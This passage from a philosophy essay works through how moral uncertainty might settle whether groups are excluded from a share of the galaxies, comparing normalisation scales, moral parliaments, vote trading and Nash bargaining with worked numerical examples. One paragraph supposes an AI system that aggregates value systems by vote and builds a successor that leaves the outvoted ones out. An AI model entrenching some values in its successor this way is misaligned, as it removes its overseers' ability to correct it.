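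If the gap between extinction and the best future is equal on all three views, the safety-focused option is much better, and the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction. If the views have equal variance, the two options are nearly equal, with the safety-focused one slightly better. Under pairwise comparison, the upside-focused option is much better.

Pairwise comparison relies on something that two views agree about, as in the earlier attempts to anchor theories on shared content. Moorhouse and MacAskill start with the unbounded view and the view bounded only above. Both count suffering in proportion to its amount and agree about every choice that involves only bad things, so it seems natural to treat a given amount of suffering as equally bad on both. The view bounded only above and the view bounded both ways agree about every choice among futures better than extinction, so the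 gap from extinction to the upper limit can be treated as equal on those two. These links put all three views on one scale. In the table, this means multiplying the unbounded scores by 10,000 and leaving the others unchanged.

Readers can check most of these results from the table if they treat eutopia and dystopia as the best and worst feasible futures. The scores below are averages over the three views, with extinction set at 0. Scores can be compared only within a row.

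| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gap from worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Pairwise links | 167 | 1,667 |

In the first row, a 10% chance of dystopia subtracts 1,000 points on the view bounded only above, and no gain on the other two views is large enough to offset it. In the last row, the upside-focused option gains 6,000 points on the unbounded view, which outweighs that loss. The table omits variance because it requires a weight for every possible future.

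### Thresholds for one exclusion

Suppose a group called the Pioneers claims a share of the galaxies, and the judge takes only two possibilities seriously. In the first, the unbounded view is correct, and including the Pioneers would lead to the best feasible future, while excluding them would lead to a common-sense utopia, so wrongful exclusion costs 1 − 0.0001 = 0.9999. In the second, the view bounded only above is correct, and including the Pioneers would lead to the worst feasible future, while excluding them would lead to extinction, so wrongful inclusion costs 0 − (−10,000) = 10,000.

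The case is deliberately extreme, and it mixes uncertainty about morality with uncertainty about what the Pioneers would do. If the fallback in the second possibility were common-sense utopia instead of extinction, wrongful inclusion would cost 10,000.8, and the thresholds would barely change.

To equalise a gap, the judge divides each cost by the size of that gap on the view the cost comes from.

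- **Extinction to best.** The gap is 1 on both views, so r = 0.9999/10,000, or about 0.0001, and p* = 0.0001/1.0001, or about 0.01%.
- **Worst to best.** The gap is 2 on the unbounded view and 10,001 on the other, so r = (0.9999/2)/(10,000/10,001), or about 0.5, and p* = 0.5/1.5, or about 33%.
- **Worst to extinction.** The gap is 1 on the unbounded view and 10,000 on the other, so r = (0.9999/1)/(10,000/10,000) = 0.9999, and p* = 0.9999/1.9999, or about 50%.

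A judge with 1% credence that the Pioneers' system is abhorrent would exclude them on the first scale and include them on the other two. At 40% credence, the judge would exclude them on the first two scales and include them on the third.

The 0.01% threshold comes almost entirely from one view's attitude to risk. Someone certain of the view bounded only above would prefer extinction to a gamble between the best and worst feasible futures if the chance of the worst exceeded 1 in 10,001. Equalising the gap from extinction to best applies nearly the same odds to the Pioneers. The threshold also depends on the placeholder score for the worst future. If that score were −1,000,000, the threshold would fall to 0.0001%, but the other two would stay at about 33% and 50%.

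The results are quite different if the view that condemns the Pioneers is the one bounded both ways, on which wrongful inclusion is a loss of only 1.

| Scale | Condemned by the view bounded only above | Condemned by the view bounded both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.01% | 50% |
| Worst to best | 33% | 50% |
| Worst to extinction | 50% | 50% |
| Variance, all four futures equally weighted | 38% | 53% |
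| Variance, worst future rare | 3% | 58% |
| Pairwise | 50% | 99.99% |

The fifth row gives the worst future a weight of 0.01%, the best 10%, and common-sense utopia and extinction about 45% each. In the first column, pairwise comparison gives the same result as equalising the gap from worst to extinction, because the two views agree about suffering. In the second column, the three scales based on extremes all give 50%, while pairwise comparison requires near certainty before excluding anyone. So no scale is consistently more cautious than the others.

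Pairwise comparison also depends on which point of agreement between the views the judge picks. If common-sense utopia were equally good on the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, the 50% in the first column would become 44%. That result depends on the placeholder score of 0.0001 for common-sense utopia on the unbounded view. If the score were one in a billion, the same point of agreement would raise the threshold above 99.99%.

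### When the universe turns out to be larger

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all three scales based on the best or worst feasible future, because the value of those futures depends on how much of the universe people can affect. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On these scales, someone with exactly the same options as before would have had to cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of what it was, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call absurd.

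For example, suppose a group claims a single star system. The unbounded view favours the claim, the view bounded both ways opposes it, and r is 1 when the two views are scaled so that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on both. The judge then learns that the universe is a billion times larger. The best feasible future becomes a billion times better on the unbounded view but hardly any better on the bounded one, which was already near its limit. Keeping the gaps equal therefore shrinks the unbounded view's unit by a factor of a billion. The threshold falls from 50% to one in a billion, although nothing about the star system has changed.

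The objection affects some pairs of views more than others. On both the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, a larger universe makes the worst future worse by the same factor, so equalising the gap from worst to extinction gives the same exchange rate between them whatever the universe's size. Equalising the gap from worst to best keeps the rate nearly constant too, because nearly all of that gap lies below extinction on the view bounded only above. For the original Pioneers, the objection therefore counts against the 0.01% but not the 33% or the 50%. It still counts against all three scales as general methods, since a judge with credence in the third view would need a rate for that view too.

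In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that more is at stake in worlds where success would secure the best possible outcome than in worlds where it would still fall far short. MacAskill agreed if this is because people converge on good values, but not if it is because value has a low upper limit. He wrote that treating 100% of achievable value as the same amount on every theory would be "a big mistake", and that it looks natural only because of the notation. Another commenter asked whether the 99.99th percentile is a safe place to fix the scale, since on an extreme view most of the value could lie in the best 0.01% of futures.

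The objection does not apply to pairwise comparison, because a given amount of suffering is the same amount in a universe of any size, so the exchange rate for the star system would not change. Variance voting avoids the objection only if it uses the fixed prior that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend. Weights based on present beliefs would change with the new information and reduce the unbounded view's influence.

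The size of the universe can also change what a bounded view recommends. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including any alien civilisations, humanity can alter the total only slightly, and over so small a range the view is almost linear. The bounded views in the example must therefore apply their limit to the difference humanity makes. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* reaches a similar result for other theories. For example, given a large enough population that our choices don't affect, average utilitarianism has the same implications as a view that adds up everyone's wellbeing above a fixed level. A judge might therefore find that two theories disagree about a group only if the rest of the universe is fairly empty.

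### How much influence should the unbounded view have?

Moorhouse and MacAskill regard variance as the most plausible statistical method and pairwise comparison as the most plausible alternative. Under both methods, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger for the unbounded view than for either bounded view. They tentatively conclude that the unbounded view should have the most influence when every option is better than extinction. This would favour inclusion in the Pioneers' case, but one outcome there is far worse than extinction, so the conclusion doesn't apply directly.

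They also mention a reply in a footnote. Someone who knew nothing about the size of the world would expect the unbounded view to have the most at stake in worlds where people could create vastly more value than they can here, perhaps infinitely more. If the view has most of its influence in those worlds, it should have very little in this one. Variance voting with a fixed prior can produce this result. Suppose the unbounded view's scores have a standard deviation of 1 in a universe like ours and a million in a much larger one, with a mean of 0 in both, and the prior gives the larger universe a chance of one in a thousand. The overall standard deviation is √(0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10¹²), or about 31,600. An r of 1 calculated from our universe alone would fall to about 0.00003, and the threshold to 0.003%. With a fixed prior, the unbounded view doesn't lose influence when astronomers discover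 a larger universe, because the prior has already reduced its influence to account for that possibility.

Pairwise comparison has the opposite problem. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) study what happens to several theories of population ethics as populations grow while the exchange rates stay fixed. Suppose admitting a group would add one person with a wellbeing of 1 to a population whose average is 10. This is a gain of 1 on the total view, whatever the population, and a loss of 9/(N + 1) on the average view, where N is the number of people already there. If a unit of average wellbeing is worth 1,000 units of the total, r is (N + 1)/9,000. With 8,999 people, r is 1. With ten billion, it is about 1.1 million, so the judge should exclude the group only if almost certain of the average view.

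Greaves and Ord show that any credence in the total view, however small, is eventually enough to decide such cases. They have some sympathy with readers who therefore reject maximising expected value. But the total view's growing influence is less strange than the effect of the astronomers' discovery, which changed the threshold in the star system case even though the stakes on each theory stayed the same. Here the threshold changes because the stakes really shrink on one theory and not on the other.

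Moorhouse and MacAskill describe comparisons between theories as "very thorny" and avoid strong conclusions. They also find that plausible methods disagree about which option is best, partly because some are sensitive to both very good and very bad outcomes, and others mainly to very bad ones. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) offers a personal estimate from draft work that, under moral uncertainty, bad things such as suffering should get about four to ten times the weight of good things such as happiness. If the bad created by wrongly including a group equaled, before weighting, the good lost by wrongly excluding it, r would be between 0.1 and 0.25, and the threshold between 9% and 20%. This range is much narrower than the one in the Pioneers' table, but using a single weight under moral uncertainty already assumes some way of comparing the theories.

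## Does a moral parliament yield a ratio or only a decision?

A moral parliament lets a judge act on several theories without putting them on one scale. Bostrom sketched the idea in a 2009 blog post about joint work with Toby Ord. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to the judge's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support, then vote, and the judge does what they decide. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede almost everything else to get that. Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor and "a bit under-determined".

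Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, specify some of the parliament's rules. Delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes or propose new options. Each then votes for one option. Under proportional chances voting, the method Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer, an option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

A theory with a credence of one in a million gets one delegate in a million, however much is at stake according to that theory. This stops a near-absolutist theory from controlling the decision, but the sizes of the losses, from which the judge would calculate r, then don't enter the vote directly.

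### A single motion to exclude

If the only motion is to exclude the Retributivists and the delegates have nothing to trade, the share who vote for exclusion is p, the judge's credence that the system is abhorrent. Each voting rule treats p differently. If a rule sets a threshold for p, it implies the ratio r that would give the same threshold in Kaplan's formula.

| Rule | Result | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
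| Simple majority | Exclude when p exceeds 50% | 1 |
| Two-thirds needed to exclude | Exclude when p exceeds 67% | 2 |
| Two-thirds needed to include | Exclude when p exceeds 33% | 0.5 |
| Proportional chances | Exclude with probability p | None |

The two-thirds rule gives an r of 2, the same as the original invented scores, but it would still give 2 if the Retributivists planned only to detain each wrongdoer for a day, because the 2 comes from the choice of two-thirds as the threshold. Defending that choice over three-quarters, which implies an r of 3, would require arguing about how much worse wrongful exclusion is, which was the original question. The third row shows that the result also depends on which option needs the special majority.

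A simple majority has the same threshold as narrow normalisation with two options, and it ignores the stakes in the same way. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to formalise the model, imagines that option A is vastly worse than option B on one theory and a tiny bit better on another theory that is slightly more probable. If this is the only decision, A wins. The contributor points out that people can face an important choice on their deathbed, which is a reason not to declare such cases out of bounds. A permanent division of the galaxies might also leave little to bargain over afterwards.

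Wei Dai (2010), in *Value Uncertainty and the Singleton Scenario*, considers an egoist's one-off decision about the far future. The egoist can either slightly raise the chance that a single power comes to control the universe, or become a million times richer if no such power arises. Control by a single power is worth as much to the egoist as a one-in-five-billion chance of owning everything. The egoist has 99% credence that the value of resources grows with their logarithm, which favours getting richer, and 1% that it grows with their square root. On the square-root view, by Dai's figures, raising the chance of a single power is about 450 million times as valuable as getting richer. Expected value therefore favours raising that chance, but in a parliament the 99 delegates for the logarithmic view outvote the one for the square-root view.

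Ord replied in the comments that he and Bostrom would multiply values by credences in this case. They intended bargaining for cases where comparison seems ill-defined, such as how much happiness is worth a broken promise. Ord also rejected simple majority rule and preferred either a random draw or bargaining that includes future decisions.

### Leaving exclusion to chance

Newberry and Ord give two reasons for proportional chances voting. It prevents a tyranny of the majority, in which a group with just over half the votes wins every time. It also encourages compromise, because every vote changes the odds, so even a large majority can gain by offering a small minority something acceptable.

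The conditional grant, which forbids the prisons, can serve as an example. Denial, the conditional grant and the full grant scored 30, 50 and 90 on the desert theory. Suppose they score 50, 47 and 20 on the welfare theory, which has 80 delegates to the desert theory's 20. A lottery between denial and the full grant is then worth

- 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 on the welfare theory
- 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42 on the desert theory.

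The conditional grant beats this lottery on both theories, so all the delegates have reason to vote for it. Under majority rule, the welfare delegates would have denied the claim outright. Maximising expected choiceworthiness can also lead to the conditional grant but, unlike the parliament, it does so only if the judge multiplies the desert scores by a number between 0.6 and 2.7.

Newberry and Ord also argue that some versions of the parliament could choose compromises that expected choiceworthiness rejects at every exchange rate. This is doubtful for the version they prefer. For any such compromise, some lottery between the extremes is better on both theories, so delegates who maximise expected scores would never all prefer the compromise to the lottery they already face.

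If no compromise is available, proportional chances voting excludes the Retributivists with probability p. Even at p = 0.98, they have a 2% chance of getting their tenth. This lottery is also more likely to be wrong than the majority's choice. At p = 0.8, exclusion is wrong with probability 20%, while the lottery is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

That may be tolerable when there are many decisions. In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) defend voting methods that use chance, but explain that these methods are fair because results average out over many decisions. They write that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should be the household's dictator. Tossing coins for the couple's everyday decisions would be better, because less is at stake each time and the advantages even out.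 Permanently excluding a value system is closer to choosing the dictator, because it is a single decision with high stakes.

Heitzig and Simmons suggest that their methods could also divide something like a budget or the seats in a parliament. A commenter on *Resolving Moral Uncertainty with Randomization* notes that a separate lottery for each small unit of resources approximates a proportional division. If the judge split the Retributivists' tenth into 10,000 equal parts and excluded them from each with probability p = 0.8, they would almost certainly get between 19% and 21% of it, or about 2% of the galaxies. If the harm they do is proportional to their share, the expected harm is the same as in a single draw. But there would now almost certainly be some prisons, which matters if even a small share is enough for suffering on an astronomical scale.

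In both versions of the parliament, the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, so they look for compromises, but the judge avoids the gamble by actually taking the option with the most votes. Bostrom intended this pretence to remove the "artificial 50% threshold" that gives a majority absolute power. But when there are only two options and nothing to trade, the delegates vote the same way whatever they believe about the lottery, so the 50% threshold still applies. The commenter on the randomisation essay finds the device "too ad hoc" and thinks it gives up much of the appeal of random voting.

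### Trading votes on exclusion

Stakes can affect the result once the delegates have a second issue to decide. Suppose they must also choose whether to spend a common fund on medicine or on catching fugitives. A theory gains the points shown if its side wins an issue, and nothing if it loses.

| | Delegates | Exclusion | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare theory | 60 | 1 (exclude) | 3 (medicine) |
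| Desert theory | 40 | 3 (include) | 1 (fugitives) |

If the delegates expect a lottery on each issue and do not trade, the expected scores are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on the welfare theory and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on the desert theory. If they trade, so that the desert delegates decide about exclusion and the welfare delegates decide about the fund, each theory scores 3. The Retributivists then get their tenth, although the judge is 60% confident that their system is abhorrent.

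This trade requires comparisons only within each theory. Multiplying both of the desert theory's stakes by 1,000 would not change what its delegates are willing to trade.

The threshold for exclusion now depends on the terms of the trade. Suppose the desert theory has d delegates out of 100, and they give up all their votes on the fund. They gain if they receive more than d/3 votes on exclusion in return, and the welfare delegates gain if they give fewer than 3d. The total vote for inclusion is then between 4d/3 and 4d, up to a maximum of 100. If the judge follows the larger vote, inclusion must win when d is above 37.5 and must lose when d is below 12.5. The threshold for exclusion is therefore between 62.5% and 87.5%, which implies an r between about 1.7 and 7. Narrowing the range would require a theory of bargaining. Even then, r would reflect how much exclusion matters relative to the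 fund under each theory, rather than a comparison of the two errors.

Now suppose the fund is worth 9 on the desert theory instead of 1, and the stake in exclusion is still 3. The fund is then three times as important as exclusion on both theories, so any trade that raises one theory's score lowers the other's. The delegates stop trading, and the parliament excludes the Retributivists by 60 votes to 40. The Retributivists lose their tenth because catching fugitives has become more important on the theory that supports them.

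In the lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves reaches a similar conclusion about a version of the model that uses a formal bargaining solution. When there are only two acts to choose from, this version cannot reflect relative stakes. With many issues, it can do so by using each theory's own comparisons between them, but the results then depend on which options one includes, as they do with normalisation.

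With more than two theories, a trade can also harm a theory that takes no part in it. Suppose the welfare theory has 40 delegates, the desert theory has 30 and a moderate theory has 30, with the original stakes for the first two. On the moderate theory, courts should punish fugitives but the Retributivists' prisons are cruel, so it favours both exclusion and catching fugitives, each worth 3 points. Before any trade, 70 delegates favour exclusion. If the welfare and desert delegates make their bargain, all 70 of them vote for inclusion. The expected score rises from 1.9 to 2.4 on the welfare theory and from 1.5 to 2.4 on the desert theory, but falls from 3.9 to 1.8 on the moderate theory.

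Such losses can outweigh the gains when people trade votes. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, models committee members who can swap votes on two issues without knowing each other's preferences, and finds that trades usually reduce the committee's total welfare. Scores from incomparable theories cannot be added up like this. But Jones also cites earlier work in which vote trading left some voters worse off and none better off, and a parliament of theories could have that problem even if the theories share no common scale.

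### Who sets the agenda?

In a comment quoted in the Polymath thread, Bostrom acknowledged that he and Ord had "not defined the rule by which the agenda is set". The Retributivists would benefit if the fund and their exclusion came up together, and their opponents would benefit if they came up separately. One contributor to the thread suggests adding dummy bills, which nobody will carry out, so that outvoted delegates have something to trade. The desert delegates could then save the Retributivists by conceding a dummy bill, and whoever wrote the dummy bills could determine the result.

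Newberry and Ord describe a dilemma about how much a moral parliament should decide at once. If it meets separately for each decision, its choices can be cyclical or self-defeating, as they can under narrow normalisation. A single session covering a whole lifetime of choices avoids this, but nobody could work out what it would decide. They recommend using common sense and convening the parliament for well-defined choices with non-trivial moral stakes. They think that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting some cyclical choices. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that any approach to uncertainty must be too reckless, too timid or inconsistent in how it ranks options across choices.

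The agenda could also include motions about who sits in future parliaments. Contributors to the Polymath thread discuss an AI system that combines several value systems by something like a vote and is building a more powerful successor. A majority could vote to leave the other value systems out of the successor. The contributors had tried and failed to find a voting system that reliably prevents this. Similarly, the welfare delegates could vote to unseat the desert delegates permanently, which would end the trades that protect the Retributivists. Delegates who believe in the lottery could agree in advance never to support such motions, which might help. But some might prefer to keep the chance of locking their opponents out first.

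Permanent exclusion also makes it valuable to learn more before deciding, and a commenter on Dai's post argues that the parliament gives this no weight. A judge's current credence must equal the average of the credences they expect to have after further research, so no delegates can expect research to increase their numbers. On the original common scale, by contrast, denying the tenth has an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 = 12 points, and learning for certain which theory is true would avoid all of that loss. The commenter suggests having each delegate predict as if their own theory were correct, so that all of them would expect research to favour them and would vote for it.

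### Other methods as voting rules

Newberry and Ord also present the parliament as a general framework in which other approaches become voting rules. Following the most credible theory, as Gracely recommends, gives the largest party absolute power. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible is a form of approval voting in which delegates make no deals. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is range voting with honest scores. Describing the methods as voting rules makes them easier to compare, but it does not provide an exchange rate between the theories' values.

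*Metanormative Methods*, Rethink Priorities' guide to a software model of a moral parliament, points out that the choice of rule can also change the decision when the delegates and their rankings stay the same. The table gives an example with the Retributivists.

| | Delegates | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare theory | 40 | Exclude | Conditional grant | Full grant |
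| Desert theory | 35 | Full grant | Conditional grant | Exclude |
| Mixed theory | 25 | Conditional grant | Full grant | Exclude |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the parliament excludes the Retributivists. Ranked-choice voting eliminates the conditional grant, which has the fewest first choices, and transfers its 25 votes to the full grant, which wins by 60 to 40. A Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, selects the conditional grant with 125 points, against 95 for the full grant and 80 for exclusion.

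Voting theory does not identify one of these rules as correct. Ecoffet and Lehman cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which implies that a deterministic voting system must give one theory all the power if it respects unanimous preferences and never lets a third option affect how it ranks two others. They add that voting systems that use chance also have significant problems. Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying the parliament may be "roughly equivalent to solving the problem of ideal governance", though they consider this a challenge and not a decisive objection. Until someone fully specifies the parliament, a judge with these delegates could exclude the Retributivists, admit them without prisons or admit them with prisons, depending on the rule.

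## Can bargaining between theories replace the ratio?

Bargaining theory can select an outcome without a voting rule or a common scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as the parties to a negotiation, which one can picture as a meeting between an advocate for each theory. The judge would proceed as follows:

1. Fix a disagreement point, or default, which is what happens if the advocates reach no agreement.
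2. For each option, subtract each theory's score for the default from its score for the option. The result is the theory's gain.
3. Discard any option that gives some theory a negative gain.
4. Raise each gain to the power of the credence in that theory, multiply the results, and choose the option with the highest product. The options include lotteries.

The formula adapts one that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, in which all parties have equal weight. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) lists four conditions and notes that only Nash's solution satisfies all four. Parties in identical positions do equally well. No other option would be better for one party without being worse for another. Removing an option that would not have won leaves the result unchanged, and so does multiplying any party's scores by a positive number.

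The judge needs the last condition. Multiplying the desert theory's scores by 1,000 multiplies its gain from every option by 1,000. If the judge's credence in that theory is 0.2, the product for every option rises by a factor of 1,000^0.2, or about 4, so the same option still comes first. A constant added to the theory's scores cancels, as it did in the cost ratio. The judge therefore needs no exchange rate between welfare and desert. But the method assumes that every theory ranks gambles by their expected score, so it cannot handle theories that only rank options.

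### Dividing the claim

Suppose the judge can grant the Retributivists any fraction x of the tenth they claim. The desert theory values this at x, the welfare theory values it at 1 − x, and both score the default at 0. If p is the judge's credence that the Retributivists' system is abhorrent, the judge maximises

x^(1 − p) × (1 − x)^p.

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − p)/x = p/(1 − x), so

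x = 1 − p.

The Retributivists get a fraction of their claim equal to the credence that their system is acceptable. When p is 0.8, that credence is 0.2, so they get a fifth of their one-tenth claim, or 2% of the galaxies. Exclusion becomes a matter of degree, and the calculation uses no cost ratio. The judge excludes the Retributivists completely only if certain that their system is abhorrent, because granting them nothing would otherwise make the product zero.

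The fraction equals the credence only because value is linear in the fraction on both theories. Suppose instead that a fraction x is worth √x on the desert theory. A certain quarter of the tenth is then as good as an even chance of all of it, so the desert advocate will accept a smaller fraction to avoid a gamble, and the Retributivists' fraction falls from 20% to 11%. Lloyd objects to results like this in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, seeing no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share. In Lloyd's example, someone has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities but gives them only about half of the money, because that theory is averse to risk and the default is a lottery.

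### When the choice is all or nothing

If the judge can only exclude the Retributivists, include them or hold a lottery between the two, there is nothing to negotiate, because a higher chance of inclusion is always worse on the welfare theory and better on the desert theory. If the default is one of these options, no other option is better for both advocates, so the default stands.

| If the advocates fail to agree | Result | Implied r |
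|---|---|---|
| The judge excludes | Exclude whenever p is above 0 | 0 |
| The judge includes | Include whenever p is below 1 | Infinite |
| The more credible theory prevails | Exclude when p exceeds 50% | 1 |
| A lottery weighted by credence decides | Exclude with probability p | None |

The judge turns the Retributivists away even at p = 0.01 if exclusion is the default, and admits them even at p = 0.99 if inclusion is the default. The decision now depends on the default instead of the ratio, and people would argue about the default for the same reasons they would argue about the ratio. Someone who thought wrongful exclusion was much the worse error would want inclusion as the default, just as they would have wanted a high r.

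The idea that the more credible theory might simply prevail comes from Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), an informal forerunner of the 2025 paper. Plant calls this overpowering and expects it to be rare when the theories' advocates must deal with each other again.

### Choosing the default

When a union and an employer negotiate, what happens if the talks fail is a matter of fact. Moral theories negotiate only in a metaphor, so there is no such fact about them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates:

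- the worst available score on each theory, even if no single option has all of those scores
- a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the judge's credence in it
- something fixed independently of the theories' scores, such as doing nothing.

They would choose whichever default makes the method's results satisfactory overall. This is little help to a judge who does not yet know which results would be satisfactory. "Doing nothing" is also ambiguous, because it excludes the Retributivists if they are waiting for a grant but includes them if they have already settled their tenth.

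Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, for two theories and two options, using the worst scores produces the credence-weighted lottery. But adding an option nobody would choose can change this result. Suppose exclusion scores 1 on the welfare theory and 0 on the desert theory, and granting the tenth scores the reverse. At p = 0.8, the Retributivists have a 20% chance of getting their tenth. They then propose the crueller prisons that made their request harder to refuse under Lockhart's principle. These prisons score −9 on the welfare theory and 0.5 on the desert theory. The worst welfare score drops from 0 to −9, so the welfare theory's gain is now 10 from exclusion and 9 from the ordinary grant. The welfare advocate loses only a tenth of the gain by conceding the grant, while the desert advocate still gains nothing from exclusion. The product is now highest for the full grant whenever p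 is below 90%, so at p = 0.8 the Retributivists are certain to get their tenth.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy is to take the worst scores only from options that no other option beats on every theory. Both theories rank the crueller prisons below the ordinary grant, so proposing them would have no effect. The remedy does not help if the default is a real event. If the Retributivists could start a terrible war over a refusal, and the judge used that war as the default, the threat would weaken the welfare advocate's position in the same way. Bargaining resists fanaticism better than maximising expected choiceworthiness does, but a theory with low credence can still win if the default is bad enough for its rivals.

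### One decision or several

Bargaining over several decisions at once can give a different result from bargaining over each alone. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who gives equal credence to two theories. One slightly favours killing one person over letting two die, and strongly favours spending $1 million on reducing extinction risk instead of on homeless people. The other strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. Bargaining over the two choices separately leads to a coin toss for each, including the killing. Bargaining over them together leads Jenny to let the two die and reduce extinction risk, which is nearly the best combination on both theories.

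The same happens with the fund that a moral parliament could spend on medicine or on catching fugitives. On the welfare theory, getting the preferred decision was worth 1 point for exclusion and 3 for the fund, and on the desert theory it was worth 3 for exclusion and 1 for the fund. At p = 0.6, bargaining over the two issues separately excludes the Retributivists with probability 60%. Bargaining over them together, with the worst scores as the default, admits the Retributivists and spends the fund on medicine, as the delegates' trade did.

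Vote trading alone left the threshold anywhere between 62.5% and 87.5%. Nash's formula picks a point in that range, but the point depends on the default. Suppose the fund goes to medicine and the judge excludes the Retributivists with probability q. The scores are 3 + q on the welfare theory and 3 − 3q on the desert theory. If the default is the worst score on each theory, which is 0, the judge maximises

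(3 + q)^p × (3 − 3q)^(1 − p).

The solution is q = 4p − 3 when p is above 75%, and q = 0 when p is between 25% and 75%. A judge who chooses the likelier outcome therefore excludes the Retributivists when p exceeds 87.5%, which corresponds to r = 7. If the default is a credence-weighted lottery, its scores of 4p and 4(1 − p) are subtracted from the two gains, and q reaches one-half at p = 75%, which corresponds to r = 3.

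Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a serious fault that bargaining's verdicts depend on how one groups decisions. Newberry and Ord's parliament had the same problem, and any grouping short of a whole lifetime's choices looks arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both choices together, so she should. This makes the grouping less arbitrary, but the verdict on the Retributivists would still depend on the judge's other powers. At p = 0.6, an assembly that controlled the fund would admit them, while one that did not would probably exclude them, even if both agreed on every moral question.

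Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main complaint is about how the formula treats gambles. When values are linear, a one-in-five chance of the whole tenth has the same expected score on each theory as a certain fifth of it, so the formula treats them as equally good. But people who want to split a donation between two causes would not usually be just as happy to toss a coin to decide which cause gets the whole sum. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness with normalised theories. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

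### Property rights for theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues choose a different default. They imagine that each theory's advocate owns a share of the decision-maker's resources proportional to the credence in that theory. If the advocates cannot agree, each spends their own share as they think best. Credence therefore affects the result by setting the default. To determine any trades, they use Nash's original formula, which gives the advocates equal weight.

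Kaczmarek and colleagues begin their case for this with Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credences. Maximising expected choiceworthiness almost never recommends this. Suppose Jane has 60% credence that a dollar does five times as much good spent on deworming as on soup kitchens, and 40% credence in the reverse. A dollar is then worth 3.4 in expectation if spent on deworming and 2.6 if spent on soup kitchens, so every dollar should go to deworming. Yet Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly in proportion to their credences, without a theory that supports the practice.

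The advocates depart from proportional division only when they can all do better. In another case, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. Spending everything on fertility treatment scores 10 on total utilitarianism and spending everything on contraception scores −10, while the scores are reversed on anti-natalism. If each advocate spends half the money on their favourite, the effects cancel and the result scores 0 on both theories. Spending everything on malaria nets would score 3 on both, so the advocates agree to that.

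Lloyd's earlier working paper develops the same idea by analogy with markets, where people with incompatible wants start with property and trade it. To settle trades, each advocate ranks the efficient bargains that leave nobody worse off than the default, and Lloyd's rule selects the bargain whose least satisfied advocate ranks it highest. Because the rule requires only rankings, it can include theories that Nash's formula cannot handle.

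With p at 0.8, the desert advocate would own a fifth of the Retributivists' tenth and give it to them, and the welfare advocate would give the rest to the other groups. If value is proportional to the area granted, this division scores 44 on the welfare theory and 42 on the desert theory, the same as the lottery in the parliament example. The Nash solution is to grant the Retributivists the whole tenth on condition that there are no prisons, which scores 47 and 50. They would get five times as much territory as under the division in return for giving up the prisons.

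If no such bargain is available, the case for proportional division is weaker here than for Jane's fortune. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that splitting the fortune is attractive partly because soup kitchens do not hinder deworming. But according to the welfare theory, the prisons do harm wherever the Retributivists build them.

Proportional division also ignores the size of the losses, which can increase the expected loss when a common scale exists. The Herders wanted to farm animals in misery, and r for excluding them was 1/4 when measured by the shared value of human welfare. With 0.4 credence that animals count, proportional division would give the Herders 60% of their claim. On the common scale, this division has an expected loss of 12 points, twice the expected loss from excluding them.

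Lloyd would reject the common scale. On Lloyd's view, one could just as well say that saving a human matters more on the theory that counts only humans, since nothing else has value there. Lloyd doubts that comparisons between theories are ever possible, and cites the difficulty of comparing average and total utilitarianism. Kaczmarek and colleagues count bargaining's insensitivity to scale as an advantage, because a barely credible religion on which saving a soul is astronomically valuable would receive only a tiny part of one's donations. But the Herders' case has no improbable theory with enormous stakes, and its two theories give the same account of human welfare. Bargaining therefore gives the judge no protection in this case, and it discards a comparison that most people would accept.

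### When any share is a catastrophe

Proportional division is most troubling if a small share is enough to do almost all the harm, as it might be with fanatics. Suppose the judge has 0.8 credence in a catastrophe theory, on which exclusion scores 1 and any grant, however small, scores 0. The remaining 0.2 is in the desert theory, which still values granting a fraction x of the tenth at x.

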